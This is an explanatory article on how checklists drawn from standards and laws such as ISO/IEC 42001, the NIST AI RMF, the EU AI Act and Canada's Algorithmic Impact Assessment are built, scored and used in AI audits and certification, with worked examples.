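# Checklists derived from standards in the evaluation and audit of AI systems

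## What is a checklist derived from a standard?

Many assessments of AI systems consist of working through a list of questions drawn from a published set of requirements (an international standard, a law or an official framework). The assessor answers each question separately, recording whether the evidence shows that an organisation or system meets the requirement. Companies use these lists to assess themselves, auditors use them to decide whether to issue a certificate, and public agencies publish them to help developers prepare for a law. The practice came from older fields, notably quality management and information security.

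Clause 5.2 of the international standard *Information technology – Artificial intelligence – Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) requires an organisation's top management to establish an AI policy. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting AI objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving the way the organisation manages AI. It must also be documented, and staff must know about it. An auditor cannot check all of this with a single yes-or-no question, so the clause becomes several questions, such as "Does the AI policy include a commitment to continual improvement of the AI management system?"

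The auditor asks for the policy, checks that it is the version top management approved, and reads it. If the policy lacks only the commitment to improvement, the auditor notes the document and the omission, and records a nonconformity, meaning a requirement the organisation does not meet. This would probably be a minor nonconformity, because a major one is a serious or systemic failure, such as having no policy at all.

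*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026), a method for auditing organisations whose AI controls physical machines, sets out what a full record contains. For each question, the assessor enters the source of the evidence and a note on it, how far the organisation satisfies the requirement, how widely it has implemented the practice, and how severe the consequences of a failure would be. The assessor then records one of five findings: conformity, opportunity for improvement, minor nonconformity, major nonconformity, or not assessed. The assessor uses "not assessed", rather than a nonconformity, when the evidence is too thin to judge.

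Other lists are laid out differently. Each check in Singapore's official list, the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, has an outcome to aim for, a process for reaching it and the evidence that would confirm the process was followed. For one transparency check, the outcome is that users and other affected people receive accessible information about the system's purpose, limitations and risks. The process is to design an in-house policy on communication with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Interactive Compliance Checklist* is simpler, with a page of statements with tick boxes and a space for comments underneath.

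### Basic terms

A standard here is any published set of requirements or recommended practices that someone can use to assess AI. Laws and official frameworks count when people use them this way. A checklist item is one question or requirement that the assessor answers separately. The assessor may be a person, a team or a program.

The evidence for a checklist answer can be a document, a record, an interview or a test result. In practice, much of it is paperwork. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, uses its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Documentation and Evidence Request Index* to request material before an audit visit. The index includes impact assessments, supplier contracts, staff training materials and records of data processing. It also includes the results of statistical accuracy tests, which are a different kind of evidence because they come from running the system.

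In a self-assessment, the organisation that builds or uses the system answers the questions itself, while in a third-party audit a body independent of both the developer and the user answers them. Under ISO/IEC 42001's definitions, an audit that a consultant conducts on the organisation's behalf is still an internal audit rather than a third-party one.

Certification is a written statement by an independent body that an organisation or product met the requirements within a stated scope. An organisation that adopts ISO/IEC 42001 decides what its AI management system covers, so a certificate may apply to only one division of a company. ISOQAR's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Gap Analysis* (2025) warns that ticking "Yes" throughout a self-assessment does not guarantee a certificate.

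*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places these activities in a chain. A law might require that AI systems be fair. A standard then specifies what fairness requires, a standard procedure sets out how to assess it, tools and metrics measure it, and a certificate confirms the result. A checklist usually falls in the middle of this chain and brings the wording of the law or standard, including any vagueness, into the assessment.

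### What the questions are about

Two lists can look alike but establish quite different things. For example, a company might use an AI system to rank job applicants.

| Subject of the questions | Example for the ranking system | What a good answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation's processes | Does the company have a procedure for assessing the system's effects on applicants? | Whether the system ranks people well |
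| The system itself | Does the ranking hold steady when an applicant rewords a CV without changing its content? | Whether a steady ranking favours one group |
| Outcomes | What share of the women who applied, and of the men, did the system select? | Why the shares differ, and whether the choices were good ones |
| Disclosure | Does the developer's report state which data went into training? | Whether the data, or the system, are any good |

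ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it covers how an organisation runs its affairs rather than how a particular product performs. Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* describes it as a practical way of managing AI risks and opportunities across an organisation, as opposed to examining the details of specific applications. Surve and colleagues divide the standard into 159 questions and apply them to an invented company that runs autonomous mobile robots. They assign 127 of the questions to the governance of the company as a whole and the other 32 to particular layers of the robots' operation, such as sensing or decision-making. They stress that conformity with the standard does not certify that a deployed system is safe or secure.

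The AI Assessment Catalog, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, starts from a single application. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach "primarily product-oriented". The assessor analyses the application's risks under six headings (fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection) and sets objectives, measurable ones where possible. The next steps are to list the measures that serve those objectives over the system's life and to argue that the application has met the objectives.

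Their example of a measurable objective is machine translation quality. The BLEU score compares a machine's translation with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. A score of at least 35 might be enough for social media posts, while medical letters would need at least 45. A system that scores 40 would be good enough for the posts but not the letters, and asking about the company's policies would not reveal this.

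Outcome lists cover what happened to people. In hiring, the usual measure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants who are selected. If a system selects 60 of 200 male applicants and 30 of 150 female applicants, the selection rates are 0.30 and 0.20. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of about 0.67, which an assessor can compare with a threshold if the rules set one. The assessor needs reliable records of who applied, which group they belong to and who was selected, but not access to the model.

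A reporting checklist is a list of what a paper or report on an AI system should disclose. A typical item is whether the authors state how they divided their data between training and testing. A study that fully and honestly reports that its model failed can satisfy every item.

Documents often mix these kinds, so it is safer to classify each item than the whole document. The Fraunhofer catalog focuses on the product but includes some organisational requirements, because an AI application can change after the assessment. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) propose a finer division for checking compliance with EU law, which separates the target of a check (data, model, processes or final product) from its method (a control or a test). Two assessors can learn different things about the same model if one confirms that a safeguard is in place and the other runs the model.

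### The main source documents

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023 (IEC, 2023). Adoption is voluntary, and independent bodies certify organisations against it. Clauses 4 to 10 contain the main requirements, from the organisation's context and leadership to performance evaluation and improvement. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) counts 38 controls in an annex. A control is a measure that maintains or changes a risk. Each organisation documents which controls it needs and justifies leaving any out, so two certified companies may have different sets. In March 2026 the European standards body CEN approved the text, unmodified, as a European standard. This approval alone does not give anyone who follows the standard a presumption of compliance with EU law. That presumption requires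 a standard written at the European Commission's request and cited in the EU's Official Journal.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework is voluntary guidance, and organisations cannot get a certificate for following it. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers the organisation's policies, responsibilities and culture. "Map" establishes what a system is for and whom it could affect, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers acting on the risks found. According to NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, govern applies across the whole organisation, whereas the other three can apply to one system at a time. Each function breaks down into short statements of a desired result, for example that mechanisms exist to keep an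 inventory of AI systems. These statements are easy to turn into questions, although NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist".

The European Union's first list grew out of ethics. On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission had set up, presented the guidelines that appear on the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) page. In them, trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust. The group also named seven requirements:

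- human oversight, and people's freedom to make their own decisions
- safety and technical robustness
- privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including diversity and the avoidance of discrimination
- good effects on society and the environment
- accountability

According to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020), the group turned these into questions after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders and presented the result on 17 July 2020. ALTAI has no legal force. Developers and users of AI fill it in themselves, and an online version returns recommendations and a radar chart with one spoke for each requirement. NIST avoids the word "checklist", but the Commission called the tool an "ethics checklist" in its announcement, which PubAffairs Bruxelles carried as *The Commission welcomes final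 Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*.

Articles 9 to 15 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, are binding law for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. They require a risk management system (Article 9) and set rules for data (Article 10), technical documentation (Article 11), automatic logging (Article 12), information for the organisations that deploy the system (Article 13), human oversight (Article 14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). The Act entered into force in August 2024, but under amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, the high-risk duties start to apply only in December 2027.

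Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already made checklists from these articles. Its non-binding *Checklist manual for requirements guidelines* (2025) describes twelve spreadsheets. Nine cover matters in Articles 9 to 15, and the other three cover quality management, monitoring after release and serious incidents.

### Why people use lists, and the standing worry

The most obvious reason to use a checklist is that no assessor could remember everything in a document like the Fraunhofer catalog, which is more than 160 pages long. A written list also makes it harder to skip an awkward question unnoticed.

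Checklists derived from standards also make evaluations easier to compare. Agarwal and Nene argue that when a law demands fairness without specifying a method, evaluators will use different methods and reach inconsistent results, whereas a common procedure lets regulators and auditors compare systems. The checklists can also be mapped to one another. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches three ISO/IEC 42001 controls, on having an AI policy, aligning it with other policies and reviewing it, to a single AI Verify check.

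Checklists can also save money. A self-assessment costs little beyond staff time, and Dhiman proposes that a company keep one library of controls and evidence for ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act, while respecting their different legal status. A completed checklist also serves as a record, so if something goes wrong, an investigator can see what the assessor asked, what the answer was and which document supported it.

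Using a checklist may become box-ticking, in which people work to produce the right answers without changing the AI. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) quotes the accounting scholar Michael Power's description of audit as "an active process of making things auditable". Organisations create the evidence that auditors examine, partly because they know that someone will ask for it. Several publishers of official guidance seem to share the concern about box-ticking. The British cross-government framework for testing AI, *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, carries a notice, much like NIST's, that it is "not a checklist or a rigid standard". Even ISO/IEC 42001 has a note under its definition of a control: "Controls may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect."

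A checklist can make it harder for a company to present a document as a practice. The Spanish spreadsheets list "documented and not implemented" and "undocumented and implemented" as separate answers, so the company would have to give a false answer. But much still depends on how thoroughly the assessor checks. A company could copy an AI policy from a template, have its board approve it, email it to all staff and be found to conform on most of the questions from clause 5.2, without changing any decision about its AI. Checks against ISO/IEC 42001's clauses on monitoring and internal audit should reveal this, provided the auditor asks for more than paperwork there too.

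## How is a standard turned into questions and a verdict?

To make a checklist from a standard, an author finds the sentences that impose requirements, splits them into single obligations, turns each one into a question and decides what evidence would answer it. The author also needs a rule for turning each answer into a finding, and another for combining the findings into a verdict. LRQA's checklist for ISO/IEC 42001 contains only the questions. Surve and colleagues released their rules along with the 159 questions of CEDAR-42001, so anyone can trace how they got from the standard's clauses to the results.

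### From clauses to questions

The first step relies on a drafting convention. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that audit and certify management systems, reserves "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations, "may" for permissions and "can" for possibilities or capabilities (ISO/IEC, 2015). Someone making a checklist can therefore look for "shall" and leave out most of the rest. The standard also has a clause of principles, such as impartiality and openness, which its introduction describes as "not auditable requirements in their own right".

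Surve and colleagues similarly took their questions only from Clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, and used the annexes on controls and guidance to inform other parts of their method. LRQA included the controls as 36 extra statements to tick.

The next step is to split the text, because one sentence can contain several obligations. Clause 9.4.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, on how auditors record a nonconformity, uses "shall" four times but yields at least six questions:

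- Did the auditor record the nonconformity against a specific requirement?
- Does the record state the nonconformity clearly?
- Does it identify the objective evidence in detail?
- Did the auditor discuss the nonconformity with the client?
- Did the auditor refrain from suggesting its cause?
- Did the auditor refrain from suggesting a solution?

The clause also gives the purpose of the discussion, which is to make sure the evidence is accurate and the client understands the problem. One author might turn that into a seventh question, while another might treat it as an explanation.

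A checklist can also keep the clause whole. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a form that India's accreditation board uses to check the bodies that certify AI management systems. It prints all of clause 9.4.5.3 in one row, with a space to name the document that addresses it and a single "Yes/No" for compliance. If a certification body's procedure covers five of the clause's six obligations, the assessor has to choose one answer and explain it in the comments.

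How finely a standard is divided affects the result. LRQA covers Clauses 4 to 10 with 26 questions, while the CEDAR list by Surve and colleagues has 159. One LRQA question is whether the management system is "established, implemented, maintained and continually improved", which combines four questions. A company that misses a single obligation fails 0.6% of the CEDAR list. On LRQA's list it fails 3.8%, or nothing if the person filling it in is generous and ticks the box anyway. Neither number of questions is the correct one. A single analyst made the CEDAR questions, and Surve and colleagues acknowledge that the standard could be divided differently.

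### Evidence, and the word "appropriate"

Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, auditors gather information by interviewing people, observing work and reviewing documents and records, and they must verify it before it counts as evidence. A checklist is more useful if it names the evidence that would settle each question. For example, LRQA asks whether people working under the organisation's control are aware of the AI policy. An email to all staff shows that the company sent the policy out, but auditors would have to interview a few employees to learn whether anyone read it. Auditors look at only a sample of the available information, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so.

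A verdict is harder to reach when the standard uses a word like "appropriate" without giving a threshold. LRQA's list includes the question "Are appropriate risk treatment options selected?" Suppose a lender finds that its AI system wrongly rejects many applicants with short credit histories, and decides to have staff review one in every 50 rejections. One assessor might accept this because the lender has chosen a treatment and documented it. Another might ask why the lender chose one in 50, and judge whether the reasons fit the size of the problem. A third might think that anything below one in ten is too few and record a nonconformity. The lender could then object that no such number appears in the standard, and the lead auditor would have to try to resolve the disagreement and record it if that failed.

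Writing a number into a checklist makes assessors more consistent, but the number will be wrong for some organisations. Asking for written reasons suits more cases, but the assessor still has to decide whether the reasons are good enough.

The rules for auditors have the same gap. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to obtain information "by appropriate sampling" but doesn't specify how many records to sample. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including that the audit team as a whole have "appropriate competence" for the scope of the audit. An auditor may therefore have to decide how many of the lender's reviewed rejections to read before judging whether the reviews are an appropriate treatment.

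### Starting from a law

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, derived their questions from New York City's law on bias audits of hiring software. In their method, which they call a criterion audit, an independent auditor checks a set of conditions, and the system counts as compliant only if all of them hold. Each condition should let the auditor reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence obtainable during the audit.

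The law explicitly requires only one thing of an audit's content, which is an analysis of disparate impact, meaning whether the tool favours some groups over others. Eight of Lam and colleagues' 14 criteria deal with this analysis. Three more concern governance, such as whether someone at the company is accountable for the risk of bias, and the last three concern the company's own risk assessment. Lam and colleagues added these six based on research and their experience as auditors. They argue that an analysis may be unreliable if nobody is responsible for it or has considered which biases are likely. This is sensible, but a company could do everything the law explicitly requires and still fail the audit. Auditors with different experience might well have added different criteria.

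Each criterion has more detailed requirements, some of which contain numbers. If the impact ratio for a group is below 0.8, the company must justify why the group is at a disadvantage. In the earlier example of ranking job applicants, the ratio was about 0.67, so the company would have to explain the disadvantage to the auditor. It would also have to test whether the difference could be due to chance, using a two-sample z-test, a standard test for comparing two proportions. With 60 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women selected, the test statistic is about 2.1, just above the usual cut-off of 1.96 for statistical significance at the 5% level.

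The figure of 0.8 determines when the company must give reasons for the auditor to assess, not whether it passes. Many of the other requirements have no number. For instance, the company must justify why its dataset is appropriate and why it has chosen a particular outcome as the "positive" one. The choice of outcome matters because counting the applicants who got an interview may give a different impact ratio from counting those who got the job.

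The audit itself has five steps:

1. The auditor learns what the system does and which processes are relevant.
2. The company submits documents, and the auditor forms a first opinion on each criterion.
3. The auditor verifies the evidence, for example by watching the company repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report showing which criteria the system met.
5. The system receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

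The audited company, rather than the auditor, runs the bias tests. Lam and colleagues chose this partly because auditors who ran the tests would be judging their own work, though they accept that such auditors may be less likely to rubber-stamp a system. They also warn that the criteria risk becoming "a checklisting exercise" if a law's requirements are too restrictive. All of them worked for BABL AI, which sells these audits, and their paper describes the method without testing whether it catches biased tools.

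### Deciding how serious a failure is

An assessor who finds that an organisation does not meet a requirement then grades the nonconformity as major or minor. *Major nonconformity*, a page from the EU's railway agency (ERA), reproduces the definition in ISO/IEC 17021-1, under which a nonconformity is major if it "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results". According to a note, several minor nonconformities concerning the same requirement or issue can together reveal a systemic failure and so amount to a major one. An assessor therefore cannot always grade each item in isolation.

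The definition leaves room for dispute even when everyone agrees on the facts. European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* describes a case from March 2018 involving ISO 9001, the quality management standard. A company could not show that its management review had covered two required topics. The certification body graded this as minor because the quality department was managing both topics anyway. The company added the topics to its review template and promised to use it the following year, and the certification body issued the certificate.

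RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, objected that the company had received a certificate without meeting every requirement. It accepted that the certification body had followed the definitions exactly, but argued that this would have been a major nonconformity under the previous edition of ISO/IEC 17021. The published reply was that the grade depends on the nature and context of the failure, and that intended results can vary even between organisations of similar size in the same business. The same omission could therefore be minor at one company and major at another.

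Certification bodies also do not always use the standard's definition of a major nonconformity. In another answer, European Accreditation addressed a certification body that had defined it as a finding with "crucial impact" on the system's objectives. This definition did not match the standard, and it would probably have led auditors to classify some major failures as minor.

CEDAR-42001 uses software to assign grades from the assessor's entries for each question. The entry for severity covers the possible physical impact, whether safety or security is at stake, whether the problem is systemic and whether it has happened before. The software checks 26 rules in a fixed order and applies the first that matches.

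The order of the rules matters because one record can match several of them. Suppose a company has failed to test its robots' emergency stop. This is both an unmet obligation and a safety-critical failure. The finding is major if the rule for safety-critical failures comes first, but it may be minor if a general rule for unmet obligations does.

With these rules, the same inputs always produce the same finding, and a reader can see which rule produced it. But the assessor must make the difficult judgements before the software runs, deciding whether the evidence is sufficient, whether the obligation is unmet and whether the problem is systemic. Surve and colleagues did not test whether different assessors would enter the same answers.

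### An invented company and a real crash

Surve and colleagues wrote the documents an auditor would want to see for their invented robot company, Meridian Robotics, and gave the company both strengths and weaknesses. Meridian has an independent emergency stop system and has validated its robots' stopping distances. However, it does not monitor how its AI models perform in service, has not defined its procedures for human oversight, and leaves the network that carries stop commands outside the scope of its management system. Some of its documents also conflict, listing controls as implemented when no operational record supports this.

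Of the 159 items, 143 conformed (89.9%). The rest were eight minor nonconformities, seven major ones and one opportunity for improvement, meaning a requirement that Meridian met but could meet better. The example used only nine of the 26 rules, so it does not show how the other 17 work.

Surve and colleagues then asked how well developed the conforming practices were. The assessor scored each item from 0 to 4 on five dimensions:

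- traceability (whether records link decisions and evidence to the obligation)
- operationalisation (whether staff follow the practice consistently)
- monitoring
- improvement
- integration across the parts of the robot system and its governance

An item reached the high-assurance band if its average for monitoring, improvement and integration was at least 2.5. Only 49 of the 143 conforming items (34.3%) did. The share changed considerably when Surve and colleagues defined the band differently.

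| Definition of high assurance | Items out of 143 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last three dimensions at least 2.5 (the main definition) | 49 | 34.3% |
| The same average at least 2.25 | 63 | 44.1% |
| The same average at least 2.75 | 32 | 22.4% |
| The same average at least 2.5, and none of the three scores below 2 | 43 | 30.1% |
| Average of all five dimensions at least 2.5 | 66 | 46.2% |

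For example, an item that scores 3 for traceability, operationalisation and monitoring, and 2 for improvement and integration, averages 2.33 over the last three dimensions, which misses the main threshold, but 2.6 over all five, which is enough. Meridian's documents generally score higher on traceability and operationalisation (averages of 2.78 and 2.72) than on monitoring and integration (1.86 and 1.65), so including the first two dimensions raises the share that passes.

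Fewer than half of the conforming items reach the high band under any of these definitions, which illustrates how an organisation can meet a requirement with a fairly immature practice. This result is not evidence about real companies, because Surve and colleagues wrote the documents and chose the bands, which are not part of ISO/IEC 42001. A low score means only that there is little evidence of monitoring, improvement or integration, and the control may still work well.

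The second application concerned a real accident in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, but then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it. Surve and colleagues could answer 51 of the 159 questions from public records and marked the other 108 "not assessed". Fifty of the 51 answers were nonconformities.

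This does not mean that Cruise did almost everything wrong, because investigators concentrate on what failed and rarely describe routine practices that worked. Surve and colleagues also used the same reports both to answer the questions and to interpret the results, so the findings unsurprisingly match the known problems. The crash also happened more than two months before ISO/IEC 42001 came out.

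The exercise does show how the extra information can help match remedies to problems. One major nonconformity concerns Cruise's communication about the accident, and another concerns the robotaxi's decision to pull over. Both would have the same grade in a list of findings, but CEDAR-42001 assigns the first to governance and the second to decision-making and control. It then recommends different remedies, such as better disclosure for the communication problem and validation of the control software for the driving problem. A certification auditor could not pass these recommendations on, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids the audit team from recommending specific solutions. They would be more useful in an internal audit.

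### Combining the findings

The simplest way to combine findings is to count them. Meridian conforms on 89.9% of items, or 90.6% if the opportunity for improvement counts as a met requirement. Either figure seems like a comfortable pass.

Under clause 9.5.2 of ISO/IEC 17021-1, which NABCB reproduces in its form, a certification body can grant a certificate only after it has reviewed, accepted and verified the organisation's corrections for every major nonconformity. For minor ones, it need only have reviewed and accepted the organisation's plan to correct them. If it cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of the main audit, it must repeat that audit before recommending certification. The people who decide on certification must also be different from those who carried out the audit.

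Meridian could not get a certificate with its seven major nonconformities open. If it corrected six of them, its score would rise to 93.7%, but it still could not get one. Another company with 30 unrelated minor nonconformities and no major ones would score only 81.1%, but it could receive a certificate as soon as the certification body accepted its plans. Both companies would fail a criterion audit based on the same items, because that kind of audit requires every condition to hold.

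Another weakness of percentages is that they depend on how the assessor treats unassessed items. In the Cruise example, Surve and colleagues could assess 51 items, of which one (2%) conformed. Dividing by all 159 items gives 0.6%, while counting the unassessed items as conforming gives 68.6%. CEDAR-42001 avoids the problem by reporting unassessed items separately and recommending that the organisation find the missing evidence.

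### Canada's points system

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire to decide how much oversight an automated decision system needs. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments must answer 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps they have taken to reduce that risk. The risk answers add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points. Questions about data contribute up to 55 points, questions about the system's impact up to 52, and questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision up to 62 combined. The maximum mitigation score is 77.

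If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score; otherwise it deducts nothing. The result is the current score, which determines the impact level as a percentage of the maximum. Level I, for systems with hardly any impact, covers scores up to 25%. Level II goes up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV, for systems with very high impact, covers anything above that.

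For example, a system with a raw impact score of 90 out of 169 (53.3%) is at Level III. The department needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction, because the threshold is 80% of 77, or 61.6.

| Mitigation points | Share of the maximum | Current score | Share of 169 | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 79.2% | 90 | 53.3% | III |
| 62 | 80.5% | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |
| 77 | 100% | 76.5 | 45.3% | II |

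A single point moves the system down a level, and the next 15 points make no difference. The deduction changes the level only for systems whose raw scores are not far above a boundary, from about 86 to 99 for the boundary between Levels III and II. A system with a raw score of 110 would fall from 65.1% to 55.3% and stay at Level III.

The level determines what the department has to do next, including the type of peer review and how far humans must be involved in decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that helps to prioritise claims give a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score is also 30, so there was no deduction, but even without one the system was at Level 1 and needed no peer review or public notice. The department used an earlier version of the questionnaire. One earlier version from the Treasury Board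 of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so points from different years are not directly comparable.

Anyone can check the system's arithmetic, but the choice of points is harder to follow. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Canadian model for giving different questions different ranges of points without explaining the criteria. It also argues that the model is incomplete because it does not consider the likelihood of harm to fundamental rights. The answers give little context. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of Canada's system for sorting visa applications, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions ask for a long written explanation.

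A department that does not know the answer to a question must select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer. If the department in the example could not answer risk questions worth six of its 90 points, its raw impact score would be 84, or 49.7% of the maximum, which would put the system at Level II without any mitigation.

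## Who applies these checklists, and what does a pass mean in law?

A company can fill in a checklist for its own use, send one to a supplier, or open its records to a certification body or a regulator. The questions may be much the same, but passing has different consequences. A team that assesses itself against ISO/IEC 42001 gains no legal status by doing so. Under the EU's AI Act, however, most stand-alone high-risk systems will need no assessment other than the company's own before they go on sale.

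### Four kinds of user

Teams inside AI companies mostly use checklists to find gaps. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign an EU code of practice, which requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for large-scale risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this measure and turns it into a detailed checklist. A developer using it might find that several managers own risks but nobody provides assurance. Appointing someone would formally close that gap, but that person would also need money, information and computing power, which a separate measure covers.

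Customers send checklists to suppliers before they buy, and the supplier can usually decline to answer. EU law will give some customers more leverage. If a company turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general text classifier to screen job applicants, it takes on the legal duties of a provider, the company responsible for putting the system on the market. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the original firm must then hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing where relevant. The original firm is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a customer should check for this exclusion before sending other questions.

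Certification bodies audit organisations for a fee, and national accreditation bodies such as NABCB and RvA check them in turn.

Regulators can ask for more than a company's chosen checklist covers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can demand information, inspect premises and impose fines, including for misleading answers. National bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain a company's AI Act documents through the authority that supervises the market. A self-assessment may therefore become evidence in a discrimination case. That gives companies a reason to answer honestly, but it may also lead their lawyers to keep the answers short.

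### How a certification audit works

Suppose a company that sells CV-ranking software and runs a customer service chatbot wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It first decides the scope, which might include the ranking software but not the chatbot. It then records its choice of controls in a statement of applicability. It might exclude the controls on suppliers because it builds everything itself, and the auditors would check whether that is true.

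The certification body works out how many days the audit will take. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to consider the client's size, complexity, number of sites and risks, so a narrow scope usually makes an audit cheaper as well as easier to pass.

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the documents and judge whether the company is ready, which includes checking that it has planned and performed internal audits. They point out anything that could become a nonconformity, and the company can fix it before stage 2. Stage 2 takes place largely at the company's premises, where the auditors check whether staff do what the documents describe.

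For example, the company's procedure might require a senior engineer to approve every change to the ranking model. The auditors would interview engineers and read a sample of the change records. If 20 of the year's 400 changes went ahead without approval and the auditors read 20 records chosen at random, they would have about a 35% chance of seeing none of the unapproved changes. Reading 60 records would reduce this to about 4%, but would take three times as long.

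The company must then deal with any nonconformities. Before it grants a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected major ones, but it needs only an acceptable plan for minor ones. Dhiman notes that certificates are typically valid for three years, with surveillance audits every year. In these smaller audits, the auditors return to earlier nonconformities, look at complaints and internal audits, and sample the rest. If the company replaces its ranking model a month after one visit, most of a year could pass before an auditor looks at the change. Auditors carry out a fuller audit before each renewal.

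ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, requires the audit team as a whole to be competent, so one member can know machine learning and another can have auditing experience. The general rules in ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbid certification bodies from selling consultancy on management systems. The firm that certifies the CV company therefore cannot have designed the company's procedures, though it still depends on the company for its fee.

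Some large AI suppliers obtained certificates early. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate in November 2024 covering four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced one for its AI management system in January 2025. Customers who rely on one of these certificates should check that its scope includes the service they are buying.

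### Singapore's combination of process checks and tests

AI Verify adds technical tests to the process checks described earlier, which cover 11 principles, including transparency, safety and accountability. The original software tests only three properties (fairness, explainability and robustness), and only in models that classify things or predict numbers. A company that uses a model to approve loans could run the software on its own computers to compare error rates between groups of applicants and then answer the process questions about who reviews the results.

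AI Verify sets no pass mark. A company that uses it receives a report to show to customers, who have to decide whether the error rates are acceptable. The report is less useful than a certificate for someone who wants a quick answer, but an informed customer can learn more about the system from it.

The original tests did not suit chatbots and other generative systems, so the AI Verify Foundation offers separate tools for them. In 2025 the foundation and Singapore's government ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that organisations rarely had suitable test data ready, so they and the testers had to create it. Another was that testers could use a language model to grade a system's answers, but only with care and human checks. The pilot gathered experience of testing real applications and was not designed to measure whether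 testing made them safer. Singapore turned the pilot into a continuing programme in July 2025.

### Who assesses high-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act has two main groups of high-risk systems. The first consists of systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The second consists of AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, for which an EU law listed in Annex I requires outside assessment.

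| Type of system | Who assesses it | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III biometric systems (remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition) | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications; otherwise an outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| Products such as medical devices, lifts and toys | An outside body, unless the product law offers another route and the manufacturer has applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements | 2 August 2028 |
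| Machinery | Whoever the EU's machinery law requires | 2 August 2028, through AI requirements to be added to that law |

Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing.

To assess its own system, a provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act. It then examines the technical documentation against the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and verifies that its development process and plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. No outsider has to see any of this before the system goes on sale, although an authority can ask for the documents later.

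Under the Act, an outside assessor, called a notified body, can go further than an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor normally would. It can examine the data used to train and test the system, demand more tests or run its own, and, if nothing else is enough, obtain access to the model. The Commission will be responsible for assessing systems that the AI Office supervises and that require outside assessment.

Many texts written before the summer of 2026 say the high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, in force since 27 July, replaced that date with the two in the table. It also clarified that systems already on the market before the new requirements apply are exempt until the provider significantly changes their design. For example, a provider that sells the first copy of its CV-ranking software in November 2027 can keep selling the same version after 2 December without meeting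 the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Two similar products could therefore be on sale together for several years even though only one has been assessed.

### What a harmonised standard adds

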